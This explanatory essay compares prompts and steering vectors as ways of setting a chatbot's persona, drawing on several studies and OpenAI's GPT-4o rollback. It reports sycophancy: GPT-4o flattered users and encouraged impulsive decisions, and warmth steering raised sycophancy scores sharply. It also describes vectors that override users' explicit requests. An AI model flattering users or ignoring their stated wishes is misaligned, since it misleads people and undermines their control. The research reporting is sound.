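Suppose a model rarely writes formally, and a user pastes in examples of formal replies. With the invented values a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, these are the chances of a formal reply:

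| Examples in the prompt | Steered away (m = −1) | No steering | Steered towards (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The same vector, switched on at m = 1, adds 10 percentage points when there are no examples and 38 when there are 16. Near the tipping point, a small change to either control can therefore have a large effect. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not:

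N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the example, the number of examples needed is 16 without steering, 4 when the vector pushes towards formality and 36 when it pushes away. A user can still outweigh an opposing vector, but needs more than twice as many examples as without steering.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas, including a narcissist and someone who believes life has no meaning. They showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 answers that fitted the persona, steered it with difference-in-means vectors at many strengths, and asked whether it would say various statements. The formula's predictions for strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and its predictions of the tipping points had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual ones. Results were similar for Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, although the correlation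 for Qwen's tipping points was 0.91. Llama-3.1-70B followed the same pattern but needed only a few examples to adopt a persona.

The formula works only within a certain range of steering strengths. On Llama-3.1-8B, this range was about −3 to 3 for some personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for others. With much stronger steering, the answers became closer to random, even after many examples. In Phi-4-mini, another small model, the vectors had no clear effect.

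Most of these tests also used yes-or-no answers, and the formula describes averages over many prompts, not single replies. More importantly for ordinary users, the prompts contained examples rather than instructions, so the formula doesn't show how many examples would have the same effect as an instruction like "please write formally".

### When the vector wins

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) needed a vector that would override participants' instructions. They planned to assign people to warmer or colder chatbots for a month, and a participant could have undone the assignment by typing "act more like a tool".

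Their vector makes Llama-3.1-70B more or less "relationship-seeking", which includes joking, claiming feelings and showing a personal interest in the user. They trained it with BiPO on conversations with warm earlier replies and conversations with cold ones, so that it would work in either context. Then they simulated users who asked for a different manner halfway through a chat. With the vector at a strength of 1.5 in either direction, the model's warmth changed by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale after the request. When a prompt had set the manner instead, the warmth changed by 3.9 to 4.5 points.

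Researchers need that stability, but a customer who plainly asked for a colder chatbot would see the request fail. Prompts can have more effect with other vectors. In Bo and colleagues' tests, stating a preference usually shifted a steered reply. Kirk and colleagues' trial used strengths no higher than 1, at which an instruction may have had more effect.

Increasing the steering vector's strength by 1 on Llama raised the warmth score by 2.39 points, while an equivalent change in the wording of a prompt raised it by 1.83 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 on GPT-4o. This supports the case for adjusting a trait with a vector, but the two methods were tested on different models, which may account for some of the gap.

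A user can't tell from the replies whether the prompt or the learned control is shaping them. In the table above, a model with 16 examples and no vector behaves like one with 4 examples and a vector that pushes toward the same behavior, or one with 36 examples and a vector that pushes against it. Someone whose request for formality fails because of an opposing vector may therefore keep rewording the request.

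### Showing people what they set

People may misjudge what an instruction will do even though they can read it. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built an interface that tries to show users the effect of a system prompt before they start chatting. The user writes the prompt, and the software runs it through Llama-3.2-3B. It then measures how far the activation at the last token lies along a persona vector for each of eight traits, including empathy, formality and sycophancy. A circular chart shows the results, with longer wedges for stronger traits.

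Eighty people each wrote a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot, predicted its traits and chatted with it for ten minutes. They could revise the prompt at any time, and about half of them saw the chart. Each of the eight traits has two poles, such as sycophantic and honest, and the researchers could analyse scores for 15 of the 16 poles. People misjudged 11 of those. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny, and less serious and sycophantic, than the scores indicated.

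The chart didn't change what people did. They wrote 1.64 versions of the prompt on average with it and 1.58 without, and their finished chatbots had similar traits. Nor did it make them more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. People liked the chart, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7, and those who had it trusted their chatbots more (5.60 against 5.13). But the change in trust over the session didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the chart may not be the reason. If the chart did increase trust, that isn't obviously an improvement, because people didn't act differently.

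The scores are also an imperfect measure of how a chatbot behaves. Karny and colleagues checked them on prompts written to express each trait at one of five levels. The levels explained 73 to 90 percent of the variation in the scores for five traits, but only about 57 percent for sycophancy and 34 percent for hallucination, the two traits users most need a warning about.

A larger study, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), tested a chart that updates during the conversation. In it, 246 people chatted with two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They saw no chart with the first version. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned them to see no chart, a chart based on the system prompt alone, or a chart that updated after every message and highlighted the largest change.

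People who saw either chart judged the chatbot's traits somewhat more accurately than people who saw none (by 0.36 standard deviations), and the updating chart beat the fixed one by a similar margin. Chatting without a chart didn't help, and in the first session people's ratings were further from the scores after ten minutes of conversation than before it. People who never saw a chart still finished the study more confident that they could predict the model.

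"Accurately" here means close to the scores shown on the chart. Karny and colleagues argue that people couldn't simply copy the answer, because they had to judge the whole conversation rather than one moment in it. Still, people who looked at the chart had a large advantage. One participant ignored it, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The empathy score had been negative on every turn, so this counted as a large error. The activations may have reflected a coldness that wasn't visible in the text. But if someone reads supportive replies and finds them supportive, the score could equally be wrong. Human ratings of the replies themselves would help settle this.

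A chart like this could also reveal a hidden vector if it measured the activations after the vector was added. But only whoever runs the model can provide such a chart, so users would depend on the company that set the vector to tell them about it.

### Undoing a setting

A user can delete an instruction but can't switch off a vector or a default trained into the weights unless the product has a control for it.

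OpenAI had to undo such a default in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. The company still considered it necessary to replace the weights, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

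The update made the assistant more flattering, which no user had asked for. It added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, so training on many such approvals can produce a default that few of them would have requested.

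OpenAI didn't catch the problem before release. It had no test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the positive results. It expected the effects to be subtle, so it didn't announce the change in advance, and users who noticed a difference had no announcement to check it against.

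Removing a control partway through a conversation may not remove its effects. The earlier replies stay in the prompt, and in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, a series of replies in one persona led the model to continue in that persona. A chatbot that has flattered someone for 30 turns may still flatter them somewhat after the vector is removed, so starting a new chat is probably safer.

### A month at an assigned dose

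To study how a setting affects people over time, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five strengths of their vector (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) and had them talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized the subject (personal matters or UK politics) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had only one session. In a separate test with 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with the strength, and the text remained coherent.

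The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones in the month-long trial. The differences are in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What people reported | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| The chatbot was engaging | +7.4 |
| The chatbot was likeable | +5.4 |
| The chatbot was helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Sadness when the week's chats ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
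| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 |
| Planning to seek AI companionship | +5.8 |
| Believing that AI is conscious | +4.9 |

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at a warmth setting of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Warm chatbots were 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, partly because people came to like the cold ones better. Sadness at the end of the week grew over time, and it grew faster with warm chatbots. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

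A month of using a warm model made no measurable difference to people's emotional or social health, and most of the other effects were modest. But companies set the warmth of models used by hundreds of millions of people, and they have been raising it. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model matched a strength of 0.28 on their scale, a little over halfway from Llama's default to the setting where attachment was strongest.

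As a side effect, increasing the warmth over the wider range from −1.5 to 1.5 raised the model's sycophancy score from 36.9 to 88.6 percent. More generally, steering a model towards a harmless trait can weaken its safety behaviour.

People saw only the text, so a prompt that produced equally warm replies would presumably have affected them the same way as the vector did. Because the researchers chose everyone's setting, the trial can't show whether people who choose warmth for themselves fare any differently.

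### Who should choose

The case for letting developers choose is that defaults save users work and can also protect them. A lonely person is unlikely to ask a chatbot to be less charming, and someone who enjoys agreement won't think to ask for less of it. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that first impressions are a poor guide here, since the cold chatbots became more engaging with use. A developer who has seen a month of data could pick a default that users would reject on the first day and prefer later. A slider wouldn't protect people who set it by how the first few replies feel.

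When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, it had far more data than any user and still chose badly, for everyone at once. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concedes that one default can't suit 500 million weekly users and promises them more control. An instruction affects only the person who wrote it, and that person can find it again when the replies go wrong. It can also reflect circumstances no developer knows about, such as when a user is practising for a hostile job interview and wants no encouragement.

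OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) introduces a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. It describes instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value, but says models should use judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. The update also drops much of the detailed guidance on style, so the public can now read less about the default style OpenAI intends for its models.

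The policy is hardest to apply when an instruction and the other evidence conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers and are little help with difficult cases. One difficult case might be a user who requests brief answers in their custom instructions but asks for more detail after nearly every answer. The model could follow the instruction and make the user ask each time. It could start writing longer answers without saying so, which saves the user effort but means the custom instructions no longer describe how the model behaves. Or it could point out the pattern and offer to change the instruction, which gives the user one more question to answer but leaves a setting they can read.
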